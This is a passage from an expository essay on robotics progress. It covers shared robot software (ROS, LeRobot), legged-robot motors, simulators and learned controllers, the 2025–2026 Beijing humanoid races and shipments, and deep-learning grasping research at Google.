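| Ghost Robotics (four-legged robots) | Autonomy software | A few months instead of many years |
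| NASA (VIPER Moon rover) | Simulator | 266 work-months of new work, with reused code that would have taken about 2,450 |
| Auterion (drones) | Flight testing | Simulation did the work of 12 full-time engineers |
| OTTO Motors (warehouse robots) | Continuing engineering | Costs would be 5–10% higher without ROS |

These estimates range from a few percent to a factor of almost 15 because they measure different things. Simbe estimated how long it would have taken to build its robot without ROS, but a start-up facing 22 years of work would have bought other software or built a simpler robot. OTTO estimated the extra yearly cost of doing without ROS, though its technology chief also said the business might not have been feasible if ROS had never existed.

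All the figures come from satisfied users, and people who work on ROS collected them. Nobody appears to have measured the savings independently, for example by timing similar teams with and without ROS.

Other evidence suggests that developers who reuse code still have much of the work to do. In a survey reported in *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), 82% of respondents said they reused source code always or very often, but 78% gave technical problems, such as missing functions or incompatible interfaces, as a reason for not reusing software. *It Takes a Village to Build a Robot* (Kolak, Timperley and colleagues, 2019) found that a ROS package usually depends on about nine others. If each of the nine independently has a 5% chance of failing on a particular robot, the chance that at least one will fail is 37%.

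In *Dissecting Robotics*, Zamalloa, Kojcev and colleagues (2017) wrote that developers of new robots still spent most of their time making parts work together. Their company was promoting its own hardware standard as the remedy, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But if they and Wyrobek were both roughly right, the share of time left for new work had risen from about 10% to less than 50%, a large gain but less than fivefold.

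### The household robot that did not follow

In May 2010, Willow Garage gave away 11 of its PR2 robots, together worth more than $4 million, to ten universities and the engineering company Bosch. The PR2 had a wheeled base, two arms and 16 processor cores. Willow Garage chose the recipients from 78 proposals and required them to share the code they wrote, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Willow Garage Giving Away 11 PR2 Robots Worth Over $4 Million*.

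Many of the proposals were for housework. Researchers at MIT wanted the PR2 to put away groceries, and a group in Munich wanted it to set a table, empty a dishwasher and prepare meals. A group at Berkeley had already spent two months programming a PR2 to fold fifty towels in a row. They now wanted it to do the laundry, from a pile of dirty clothes to a folded stack. Pieter Abbeel, who led the Berkeley group, expected that building on one another's software would "significantly boost the rate of progress in robotics".

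These groups had nearly ideal conditions for testing Gates's diagnosis, because they had the same robot and basic software and could use each other's code. If duplicated programming had been the main obstacle, a general household robot should have followed fairly soon. Miller expected people to be able to buy a reliable one for $2,000 to $4,000 within a decade, but more than a decade passed without one.

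Standard software was therefore not enough. Hardware may also have held the groups back, since Miller described the PR2 as "slow as molasses". The robot's $400,000 price limited how many people could try to make it do general housework, and only about 50 PR2s existed by 2014, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014). But the price does not explain why groups that got one for free could not do it.

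Robots that mainly had to move around buildings did much better. In 2009, Quigley and colleagues considered indoor navigation mature enough to work "out of the box", and a ROS user could start a complete navigation system with one command. By 2016, companies were selling ROS-based robots that made deliveries in hotels, managed warehouses and checked stock in shops. By 2022, OTTO's robots had travelled 1.5 million kilometres running the second version of ROS.

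The same shared software was available for navigation and housework over the same years. ROS could package the good general methods that researchers already had in 2009 for navigating a building, but they had no such methods for handling whatever lies around a kitchen.

### What shared code did for research

Defenders of code sharing can reply that a household robot is too narrow a test. Sharing also makes it cheaper to start a robotics company. Ghost Robotics released its four-legged robot after about 30 engineer-years of work, and in August 2021 it had 23 employees, while some competitors were ten times as large. If Moravec was right that discovery depends on making enough attempts, lower startup costs should eventually lead to more discoveries, though nobody has measured how many.

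Sharing code also lets researchers compare methods. Tully Foote, one of the developers of ROS, said on the Audrow Nash Podcast that before ROS, reproducing another university's results generally meant reimplementing the whole algorithm. A shared program gives everyone the same baseline. Thomason and colleagues, for example, could measure their faster motion planner against MoveIt.

MoveIt also helped planning algorithms spread from theory papers to working robots, because roboticists can use random sampling without knowing how to program it. But sharing the code spread an inefficient way of running the algorithms, which MoveIt's many users did not fix in a decade. The improvement came from a small group that included Kavraki, one of the inventors of the roadmap planner.

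ROS 2, the second version of ROS, helped OTTO run a larger fleet of robots, though OTTO could probably have done so without it. In the original ROS, nodes needed a central name server to find one another, and messages often got stuck on unreliable wireless links. ROS 2 removed the central server and adopted an existing industrial standard for sending data. OTTO had been unable to test more than 25 robots on one network with the old version, but with ROS 2 it ran more than 100 in a single building. OTTO had already picked the same standard on its own, and would probably have reached the larger fleet after hundreds more hours of engineering.

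### Sharing computers and experience

In 2010 James Kuffner, a roboticist at Google, introduced the term "cloud robotics" for a more ambitious kind of sharing. Robots would send difficult calculations to remote computers and download maps, object descriptions and skills that other robots had acquired.

Remote computing eases the limit Moravec described, because the robot no longer needs a powerful computer of its own. The robots that Stanford and Willow Garage designed ROS for already sent vision and speech processing to larger machines over a wireless network.

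A robot may have to wait while its policy calculates the next movements. LeRobot, an open-source robot-training toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face, handles this delay by separating the calculations from the movements. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) timed several policies on different computers. π0, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, took about 0.21 seconds per prediction on a powerful graphics card and could not finish within five seconds on a 2021 laptop. With LeRobot, a remote computer can run the model and send the robot movements in batches. For an arm that needs 50 commands a second, each batch must contain at least 11 to cover the 0.21 seconds until the next one, plus a few more for the network delay.

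Sharing robot experience requires recordings that other people's programs can read. LeRobot has a common format for these, and by September 2025 more than 2,200 contributors had used it to publish over 16,000 datasets. Over half of the datasets came from the SO-100 and SO-101, small robot arms that people can build from 3D-printed parts for about €225 each.

These cheap arms account for far fewer of the recordings. Their 9,126 datasets contain about 137,000 recordings, or about 15 per dataset. The Panda, a more expensive arm common in laboratories, has 588 datasets but about 927,000 recordings, or nearly 1,600 per dataset. Cheap hardware and shared tools have brought many newcomers into robot learning, but large research projects still supply most of the data.

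LeRobot also includes ready-made versions of recent algorithms, and a user can train a policy in fewer than 100 lines of code. One of the most popular algorithms, ACT, can learn a task from as few as 50 demonstrations. But the user must retrain the policy whenever the task's conditions change, and sharing ACT with thousands of people does not remove that weakness.

Cadene and colleagues complain that robot-learning tools are fragmented and that teams waste effort adapting them to one another, much as Wyrobek complained before ROS existed. The problem came back partly because methods changed. ROS standardised the messages between separate programs for recognition, planning and control, but a trained policy can replace several of those programs. Researchers then needed standards for demonstrations and trained models, which ROS had not provided.

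NVIDIA is helping to build the new standard. In a workflow NVIDIA planned with Hugging Face, developers collect demonstrations by remote control and in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator, and store them in LeRobot's format. They then train a policy, test it in simulation and run it on a robot with an NVIDIA computer. In July 2026, NVIDIA also added GR00T 1.7, an open model for humanoid robots, to LeRobot. The company sells processors for every stage of this work, so it benefits when more people do it.

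So far, shared code has mostly spread existing abilities and contributed only indirectly to new ones. Shared recordings could contribute more directly. A navigation package does much the same thing in every laboratory that installs it, but recordings from a thousand laboratories might train a policy that none of them could have trained alone. This would require a learning method that can benefit from such a mixture of robots and tasks.

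## Walking and running robots: motors, simulators and learned controllers

The shortage of recordings has largely not held back walking robots, because a simulator can produce nearly all the experience a walking policy needs. In 2015 some of the world's most expensive humanoids fell over while opening doors, and in 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon faster than any person ever has. Between those years, engineers changed the motors, simulators and controllers, often in the same robot, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

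### Hopping machines, ASIMO and the falls of 2015

A leg can push on the ground but not pull on it, and only where a foot is touching. In the early 1980s Marc Raibert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a machine with a single springy leg that had to keep hopping to stay upright. Raibert split its control into three jobs. The leg's thrust set the height of each hop, the hip levelled the body while the foot was on the ground, and the foot's landing point controlled the speed. The rule for the landing point was

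x = vT/2 + k(v − v*)

where x is how far ahead of the hip the foot lands, v is the current speed, v* the desired speed, T the time the foot spends on the ground and k a constant. At 2 metres per second with a contact time of 0.2 seconds, a foot that lands 20 centimetres ahead keeps the speed steady. To slow to 1.5 metres per second, with k at 0.1 seconds, the foot lands another 5 centimetres ahead and acts as a brake.

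The rule took almost no computing, and Raibert's group extended it to running robots with two and four legs. It was an algorithmic breakthrough, but the robots drew their power through hoses and could not leave the laboratory. Boston Dynamics, which Raibert founded in 1992, later built hydraulic robots that carried their own engines. Katz (2018), in *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots*, explains that hydraulic legs survive hard landings because the shock spreads over a large surface of fluid rather than a few gear teeth. However, hydraulic legs waste a lot of energy.

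Honda's humanoid ASIMO, presented in 2000, relied on careful planning. Its controller kept track of the zero moment point, the spot under the foot where the ground's push, added up over the whole sole, effectively acts. While that point lies inside the sole, the foot stays flat and the robot does not tip. If the robot's centre of mass is at position x and height h, and accelerates forwards at a, the point lies at

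p = x − (h/g)a

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose the centre of mass is 60 centimetres up, directly above the ankle, and the sole reaches 10 centimetres in front of the ankle. Braking moves the point forwards, and at 1.6 metres per second squared it reaches the toes. If the robot brakes harder, it tips. ASIMO planned its steps to stay within such limits and followed the plan with stiff, heavily geared motors. This worked well on flat floors and much less well when the ground differed from the plan.

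Humanoid robots still had little margin for error at the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015. They had to open a door, turn a valve, cross rubble and climb stairs while remote operators guided them over a poor radio link. Many fell, and several teams later blamed operator errors and ordinary bugs. The winner, South Korea's DRC-Hubo, had wheels at its knees and knelt to roll wherever it could.

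### Why low gearing made legs tougher and easier to simulate

An electric motor works best when it spins fast with little torque, or turning force, but a leg needs to move slowly with a lot of torque. A gearbox with ratio N divides the motor's speed by N and multiplies its torque by N. It also multiplies the motor's apparent inertia, its resistance to being turned from outside, by N², as *Modeling and Application of Series Elastic Actuators for Force Control* (2009) points out.

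Wensing, Wang and colleagues, in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, compared their four-legged robot with an earlier Hubo humanoid. Hubo used small motors with 160:1 gearing, while the Cheetah used large motors with 5.8:1 gearing. The spinning part of the Cheetah's motor has about 91 times as much inertia as Hubo's, but gearing multiplies the inertia felt at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, which is 25,600 for Hubo and about 34 for the Cheetah. Hubo's joint is therefore about eight times harder to turn from outside. A leg with such stiff joints barely gives when it hits the ground, so the shock goes into the gears and the body.

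Engineers can also protect the gears by putting a spring between the gearbox and the leg, which makes a series elastic actuator. The spring absorbs shock but slows force control. Wensing and colleagues calculated that a typical spring would cut the frequency at which the Cheetah's leg can regulate force from about 80 cycles per second to 13.5. At that rate, one cycle takes 74 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 60 milliseconds each foot spends on the ground at 6 metres per second. The Cheetah uses low gearing instead of a spring, and it softened impacts 90% as well as a hypothetical version with one, compared with 52% for Hubo.

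A robot with low gearing needs a motor with a lot of torque for its weight. Torque rises with the motor's diameter, and a Cheetah motor with no gears would have been 76 centimetres across. The designers instead chose the widest motor that fitted into 12.5 centimetres and added one stage of gears.

Low gearing also makes a joint easy to simulate. Because there is little friction, the torque at the leg is roughly the motor current times a constant, so a simulator needs only a short formula and some limits. Katz mentions torque errors of about 10% on a later Cheetah, mostly from gearbox friction, but its controller could ignore them. By contrast, a published model of one spring-based joint had nearly a hundred parameters.

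Low gearing was a design idea that spread because prices fell. The second and third versions of the Cheetah used expensive custom motors. For the smaller Mini Cheetah, Katz used a motor that was mass-produced for large drones and sold for $60 to $90. A complete joint cost about $300 in parts, between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a joint of the larger robots, and the whole twelve-joint Mini Cheetah cost less than one of their joints. The robot was also small enough to crash safely, so the laboratory could try a backflip, which Katz believed no four-legged robot had done before. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) describes a similar leg, with hobby motors and 9:1 gearing, that anyone can copy.

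The drone industry paid for the cheap motors, as the steady view would predict, but engineers still had to work out how to build a leg around them. Low-geared joints that sense force through the motor had already worked in small touch-feedback devices, but nobody had used them for the much larger forces of running before the Cheetah.

### Model-predictive control

Katz's post *Hello There, Mini Cheetah* (2019) credits a colleague with nearly all the robot's software, including its model-predictive controller. This kind of controller plans a fraction of a second ahead and keeps revising the plan:

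1. Treat the robot as a single rigid block and ignore the mass of its legs.
2. Given a timetable of which feet will be on the ground, predict how the block would move under any choice of foot forces.
3. Choose the forces that keep the block closest to the desired motion. Each foot may only push, and its sideways force may not exceed its downward force times the friction coefficient, or it would slip.
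4. Apply the first of these forces, measure the result and start again, dozens of times a second.

Ignoring the legs' mass makes the problem convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only better than those close to it. It can therefore finish within milliseconds on a small onboard computer. The simplification is accurate only if the legs are light. The Cheetah's legs are light because its motors sit at the hips and shoulders, and this hardware design made the algorithm practical.

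With this method, people still have to choose the timing of the footsteps, and modelling the robot as a rigid block doesn't help when it is lying on its side with a leg trapped underneath.

### A learned motor model

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that hand-designed controllers need months of tuning for each new robot or manoeuvre. At ETH Zurich in Switzerland, they trained a policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. The springs in all twelve of ANYmal's joints made it harder to simulate than the Cheetah.

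Hwangbo and colleagues solved this by learning the motor model from data. They collected more than a million measurements from the robot's twelve identical joints in less than four minutes, by having it move its feet up and down at varying speeds while they pushed it by hand. They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its speed and position error, both current and over the previous 0.02 seconds. The network's typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised model in which the motor responds instantly.

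The training also varied the simulated body, using 30 versions of ANYmal with masses up to 15% too high or too low and joints up to 2 centimetres out of place. A policy trained on one exact simulation can come to depend on its errors, so training on 30 slightly different robots improves the policy's chances of working on the real one.

The team then tested how much the motor model mattered by repeating the training with the idealised motor, and then with a conventional model they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling. The robot and the learning algorithm were the same in all three cases, so this is unusually clear evidence that the simulator's inaccuracy had been the obstacle.

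The successful policies followed speed commands more accurately than the best earlier controller and used less torque. A separately trained policy got ANYmal back on its feet from nine awkward positions, including one that was almost upside down. Designing the rewards for walking took about two days.

The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer, and a typical training session took roughly four hours. If computing speed doubles every two years, a 2009 desktop would have been about 32 times slower and would have needed more than five days. That would have been feasible, so computing power alone does not explain why nobody did this ten years earlier, although few people would have had the patience to repeat such long sessions dozens of times.

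### Four thousand robots on one graphics chip

Two years later the repetitions became cheap. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the whole process onto a single graphics processor. Earlier set-ups usually simulated the robots on an ordinary processor and trained the network on a graphics chip, and copying data between the two could take up to 50 times as long as processing it. Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym, a simulator from NVIDIA that keeps everything on the graphics chip. Training works like this:

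1. The simulator places 4,096 copies of ANYmal on tiles of flat, rough, sloping or stepped ground. Each copy gets its own friction and a random command to walk at some speed in some direction.
2. Fifty times a second, the policy receives each robot's speed, tilt and joint positions, plus 108 heights of the surrounding ground, with noise added. It returns a target angle for every joint.
3. The simulator works out what happens and awards a reward for matching the command, minus penalties for jerky movement, effort and collisions. Every ten seconds it shoves each robot.
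4. After 24 steps, or about half a second, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy using all 98,304 recorded moments, and the robots carry on.
5. A robot that walks off its tile moves to a harder one, and a robot that gets less than half as far as it should moves to an easier one. The stairs grow from 5 to 20 centimetres.

The policy is finished after 1,500 such adjustments. By then the robots have walked for 34 days in total, or 12 minutes each, and training has taken less than 20 minutes of computer time. A policy for flat ground takes under four minutes. Earlier policies for rough ground took between 12 and 120 hours, so training became roughly 36 to 360 times faster, although the earlier projects used different computers and tasks.

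This gain came from changes to the algorithm as well as from the chip. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, but with many more the policy got sharply worse, because each robot contributed too short a stretch of walking to learn from. Rudin and colleagues had to find new settings for the algorithm and correct how it handled robots that ran out of time. Graphics chips had been fast enough for years, so this is another hardware overhang, like the unused vector instructions in motion planning.

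Faster training let researchers try many more policies, but it did not immediately make the robot better. In the 120 hours that one earlier policy had taken to train, a researcher could now train 360, which helps greatly when half the work is adjusting rewards. OpenAI's simulator-trained robot hand had needed several months for a single policy. On the real ANYmal, the team limited the policy to 0.6 metres per second because the robot's map of the terrain was unreliable at higher speeds.

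With simulation, nobody has to record the 34 days of walking on a real robot, and the simulator can vary the robot as easily as the ground. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) reports that adding more kinds of robot body helped walking policies generalise more than adding data from the same bodies did.

### How new was the learning algorithm?

Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is now a standard choice for walking robots. It is a policy-gradient method. The policy acts with some randomness, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. If it changes too much at once it can ruin a policy that was working. PPO prevents this by maximising the average of

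min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A measures how much better than expected an action turned out, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Rudin and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so raising a good action's probability by more than 20% adds nothing to the objective, and the update stops there. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compared several versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks. On one task, training without any such limit produced a policy worse than the random one it started from.

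Researchers were already using policy gradients on walking robots in 2004. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) cites two papers from that year, one on a four-legged robot and one on a two-legged robot. Hwangbo and colleagues achieved the breakthrough on ANYmal without PPO. They used an older relative, trust region policy optimisation, with its default settings, and noted that various other algorithms would also be suitable. PPO is simpler to program, which probably helped it spread, but the learned motor model and the fast simulators were newer and mattered more.

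Better algorithms can also reduce the need for a simulator. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues expected complex skills to take weeks or months to learn on a real robot. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a real four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch with 20 minutes of its own experience. But it learned only basic walking, and simulation is still better for training that involves repeated falls down stairs.

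### The same robot with a new controller

Three four-legged robots, including the Mini Cheetah and Boston Dynamics' commercial robot Spot, have run under both hand-designed and learned controllers. In 2019, MIT researchers reached 3.7 metres per second on the Mini Cheetah with a refined version of model-predictive control. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a sustained 3.9 metres per second on the same robot with a learned policy, which also ran on grass, ice and gravel. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of controller on Spot.

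| Robot | Top speed, hand-designed controller | Top speed, learned controller | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s (2019) | 25% |
| Mini Cheetah | 3.7 m/s | 3.9 m/s (2022) | 5% |
| Spot | About 1.6 m/s | 5.2 m/s (2025) | Over 200% |

Spot's gain is large, but its standard controller is a commercial product, and Boston Dynamics had good reasons to make it cautious. The researchers also attached an extra NVIDIA computer to Spot. Learning added much less on the two research robots, where engineers had already tried hard to go fast. ANYmal's hand-designed controller had beaten the previous one by 50%.

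Comparing different robots makes hardware look more important. The MIT Cheetah ran at 6 metres per second under a hand-designed controller, four times as fast as ANYmal under a learned one. ANYmal's joints can turn at 12 radians per second and the Mini Cheetah's at 40. ETH Zurich built ANYmal to be robust and versatile, so the speed comparison is unfair. But no controller could have made ANYmal as fast as the MIT Cheetah, because at 1.5 metres per second it had already reached its motors' speed and torque limits.

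Learned controllers improved other abilities, such as getting up after a fall, more than they improved speed. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a newer ANYmal crosses obstacle courses and climbs onto a platform 0.9 metres high, again with its motors at full torque. Stronger motors help more when the controller can use all their torque, so progress in motors and progress in controllers each increase the benefit of the other.

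Spot also shows that the simulator still has to be tuned to match the real robot. Miller and colleagues recorded the real robot following a series of commands, then used an optimiser to adjust eight simulated values for joint friction and motor limits until the simulated robots' movements were statistically similar to the real one's. One round of this was enough for them to keep the joints' friction and stiffness fixed and randomise only things like the ground, the load and the starting position.

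### The Beijing half-marathons

Humanoids use similar motors and training methods, and they have had a public race since 2025. That April, 21 robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Operators had to guide most of the robots the whole way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

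More than 100 teams entered robots in the Beijing half-marathon on April 19, 2026, and about 40% of the robots navigated on their own, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). The winner, Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, ran autonomously and finished in 50:26, faster than the human record of 57:20. Staff had to help it up after it hit a barrier and fell in the final sprint (ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026)).

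| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Entrants | 21 robots | Over 100 teams |
| Autonomy | Operators guided most robots | About 40% autonomous |

Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished sooner, in 48:19. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its official time to 57:59, according to Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*. Comparing the two Honor robots provides a rough experiment, as Tesla's remote-controlled drinks servers did. The remote-controlled robot was only 4% faster, so route-finding was no longer much of an obstacle on a marked course. Both robots still relied on onboard software to stay upright.

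Much of the speed came from the body. Lightning has legs about 95 centimetres long and liquid cooling. Cooling matters in a long race because it limits how much torque a motor can sustain, and the heat in a motor grows with the square of its torque. Katz's joint can produce 17 newton-metres briefly but only 6.9 continuously, because at 17 it generates about six times as much heat. A cooling system that removes twice the heat allows about 41% more continuous torque from the same motor.

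In a 400-metre final in Beijing in August 2026, three of the four teams used the same robot, Honor's Lightning, which allows a rough comparison of teams on the same hardware. They finished within 0.63 seconds of one another, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The fourth team won with a Tiangong Ultra in 38.15 seconds, 1.3 seconds ahead of the fastest Lightning. The robot apparently mattered more than the team, unless all three Lightning teams were running Honor's own software.

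The 100 metres results at the same games suggest that software could still make a difference. Tiangong robots ran the distance in 9.32 to 9.39 seconds in the preliminaries and in 8.86 seconds no more than a few days later (Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026)). That is too little time to develop new motors. The teams may have changed the controller's settings or accepted a higher risk of falling.

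Few people would have predicted how much robots would improve from one half-marathon to the next, though surveys had asked AI researchers when a two-legged robot would outrun people. The technology behind the improvement was less surprising, since Lightning averaged 7 metres per second and four-legged electric robots had run at 6 a decade earlier.

### Prices and shipments

Four-legged robots became cheap before humanoids did. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot for $74,500 in 2020. The Chinese company Unitree offered its much smaller Go1 from $2,700 in 2021 and the Go2 from $1,600 in 2023, although the cheapest versions do not let buyers program the legs. Unitree's humanoid G1 started at $16,000 in 2024, and its humanoid R1 at $5,900 in 2025.

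The 72% fall in Unitree's average humanoid price between 2023 and 2025 works out at 47% a year, much faster than prices fall for most machinery. Part of the fall came from selling smaller robots, since the G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and the earlier H1 about 1.8. Prices may fall further even if parts don't get cheaper, because Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots together earned a gross margin of 60% in 2025, according to UDN's *TrendForce：今年中國人形機器人產量年增94% 宇樹智元拿下八成市場* (2026), which means production costs were 40% of the price.

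Research firms disagree about how many humanoids the industry shipped in the first half of 2026:

- IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier (Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*).
- Counterpoint counted over 22,000, up nearly 300%, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026)).
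- Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up 272%, and expected close to 60,000 for the year (Hindustan Times (2026)).

Their growth rates all imply that the industry shipped around 5,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2025. Smart Analytics Global also expected revenue of about $1.6 billion for 2026, or roughly $27,000 per robot. China accounted for 77.9% of the shipments in IDC's count, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

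Most of these robots do not do physical work. According to Counterpoint figures in UDN's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026), over 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19% to guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. A robot with good legs and very limited hands can dance or show people round an exhibition, but in a factory it usually has to pick things up.

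## Grasping and robot hands: deep learning arrives from computer vision

A walking robot mostly has to deal with the ground, but a robot hand may have to pick up thousands of different objects, many of them new to it. Grasping improved quickly in the 2010s, largely because researchers outside robotics had found a much better way to recognise objects in photographs. Robotics groups adapted that method, and their experiments show what else it needed for grasping.

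### Grasping by force analysis

The older approach to grasping starts from the object's shape. A fingertip slips when the sideways force on it exceeds its pressing force times the friction coefficient, μ. Two fingertips can therefore hold an object only if the line between them is within arctan μ of the perpendicular to the surface at each contact. When μ is 0.5, that limit is about 27 degrees.

Two small fingertips squeezing a round can 6 centimetres across will hold it as long as the line between them passes within about 1.3 centimetres of the can's centre. For a pencil 8 millimetres across, the margin is less than 2 millimetres.

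Programs such as GraspIt! compare possible grasps by how strong a push or twist each could withstand. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dex-Net 2.0* that these methods typically assume exact knowledge of the object's shape and the contact points. Engineers usually calculated good grasps in advance for a library of 3D models. The robot then had to separate an object from its background, recognise it and line up its own 3D measurements with the stored model. If each step works 90% of the time, all three work only 73% of the time. An object outside the library has no stored grasp.

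In a 2012 keynote, Gill Pratt said that grasping was a solved problem. In *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), Correll, Bekris and colleagues think this belief came partly from testing robots on separate objects on a table, with nothing in the way.

### Old networks, gaming chips and a million photographs

Also in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional neural network to recognise objects. This kind of network applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, so it does not have to learn what a cup looks like separately for every position. Their network had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

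The network had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 18.9% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than earlier methods achieved. A version of the network won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

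Convolutional networks were decades old by then. Robohub's *Envisioning the future of robotics* (2017) gives the usual explanation for the wait, that computers in the 1980s and 1990s were too slow and datasets too small. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on two GTX 580 graphics cards, made for video games. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so they split it across both. Training took five to six days. On a processor 20 times slower, each training run, including failed ones, would have taken almost four months.

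The contest helps to separate the three ingredients. All the contestants had the same photographs, so the dataset can't explain why one team did so much better than the rest. Anyone could buy the graphics cards. The winners differed in their method and in the efficient code they wrote to run it on those cards. They also made smaller improvements, such as a simpler formula for the network's units that made a test network learn six times faster.

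The network was an algorithmic breakthrough compared with its rivals, but it differed from the networks of the 1990s mostly in scale. It ran on graphics cards that the games industry had already paid to develop, and its dataset had existed for only about three years.

Some people had already backed parts of this combination. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and Fei-Fei Li's group had built ImageNet because Li thought vision programs needed far more examples. Moravec had argued since 1976 that vision programs needed more computing power. But most of the contestants had chosen other methods, even though they were specialists with every reason to pick the best one. The result is also some evidence against Yudkowsky's "really big rock" objection to relying on computing power.

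### Google's rows of arms

Within a few years, robotics groups were training networks to find grasps in images, at first on small sets of pictures that people had labelled. Google then tried to create a large dataset for grasping, as ImageNet had been for image recognition, and Krizhevsky joined the project. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months.

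The robots labeled their own attempts. An arm counted a grasp as successful if its fingers had not closed completely. To detect thin objects, it also compared photographs of the bin taken before and after it dropped whatever it held. People only switched the robots on and changed the objects. The first attempts were random and succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. For about half the dataset, the arms used the latest version of the network rather than random motions.

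The trained system controls an arm as follows:

1. The network receives a camera image and a proposed movement of the gripper. It estimates the chance that making this movement and then closing the fingers would pick something up.
2. The program tests 64 random movements, keeps the best six and draws 64 new ones similar to those. It does this for three rounds.
3. The arm starts the best movement, and the program repeats the process with a new image two to five times a second.
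4. If closing the fingers immediately is at least 90% as promising as the best movement, the gripper closes. If it is no more than half as promising, the arm rises and tries another spot.

On objects not used in training, the system failed in 20% of 100 attempts, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system using a depth camera. Levine and colleagues also tested a version that looked only once before choosing a spot and reaching for it. It failed 43% of the time despite using the same network design and training data, so constant correction mattered as much as learning.

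They then retrained the system on smaller parts of the dataset and had it empty a bin without putting objects back. In 30 attempts per bin, it failed 47.5% of the time with roughly the first eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. On average, each doubling removed a little over a quarter of the failures. At that rate, reaching a 1% failure rate would have required almost 400 times as much data as the full dataset, or about 65 years of collection with the same arms. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because a better network had chosen the later attempts in the dataset, so the added data was also of higher quality.

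### A better algorithm on similar data

Two years later, another Google team reached a much lower failure rate without collecting more data. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven arms and about 580,000 attempts. Levine's network estimated the chance of success of the next grasp only. QT-Opt uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of a whole sequence of movements. The value Q of an action a in situation s should match

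Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, a′ is the best action available there and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A successful lift earns 1, and every step before the end costs 0.05.

Suppose a block is wedged among others and grasping it now would work half the time, so that action has a value of 0.5. Pushing it free brings an immediate reward of −0.05 but makes the next action worth 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the push is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.76, so the robot pushes first. The trained robots separated blocks before grasping them and knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

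Kalashnikov and colleagues tested both methods on the same kind of robot with new objects.

| Method | Training attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, their original data | 900,000 | 78% |
| Levine and colleagues, part of the newer data | 400,000 | 67% |
| QT-Opt, recorded data only | 580,000 | 87% |
| QT-Opt, with 28,000 fresh attempts added | 608,000 | 96% |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to testing the algorithm alone. The new method cut failures from 33% to 13%, but it also used more of the newer data, because the old method could not learn from attempts in which the gripper never closed. Adding 5% more data then cut failures from 13% to 4%. The kind of data mattered more than the amount, because the extra attempts came from the trained policy itself and exposed the mistakes it was still making.

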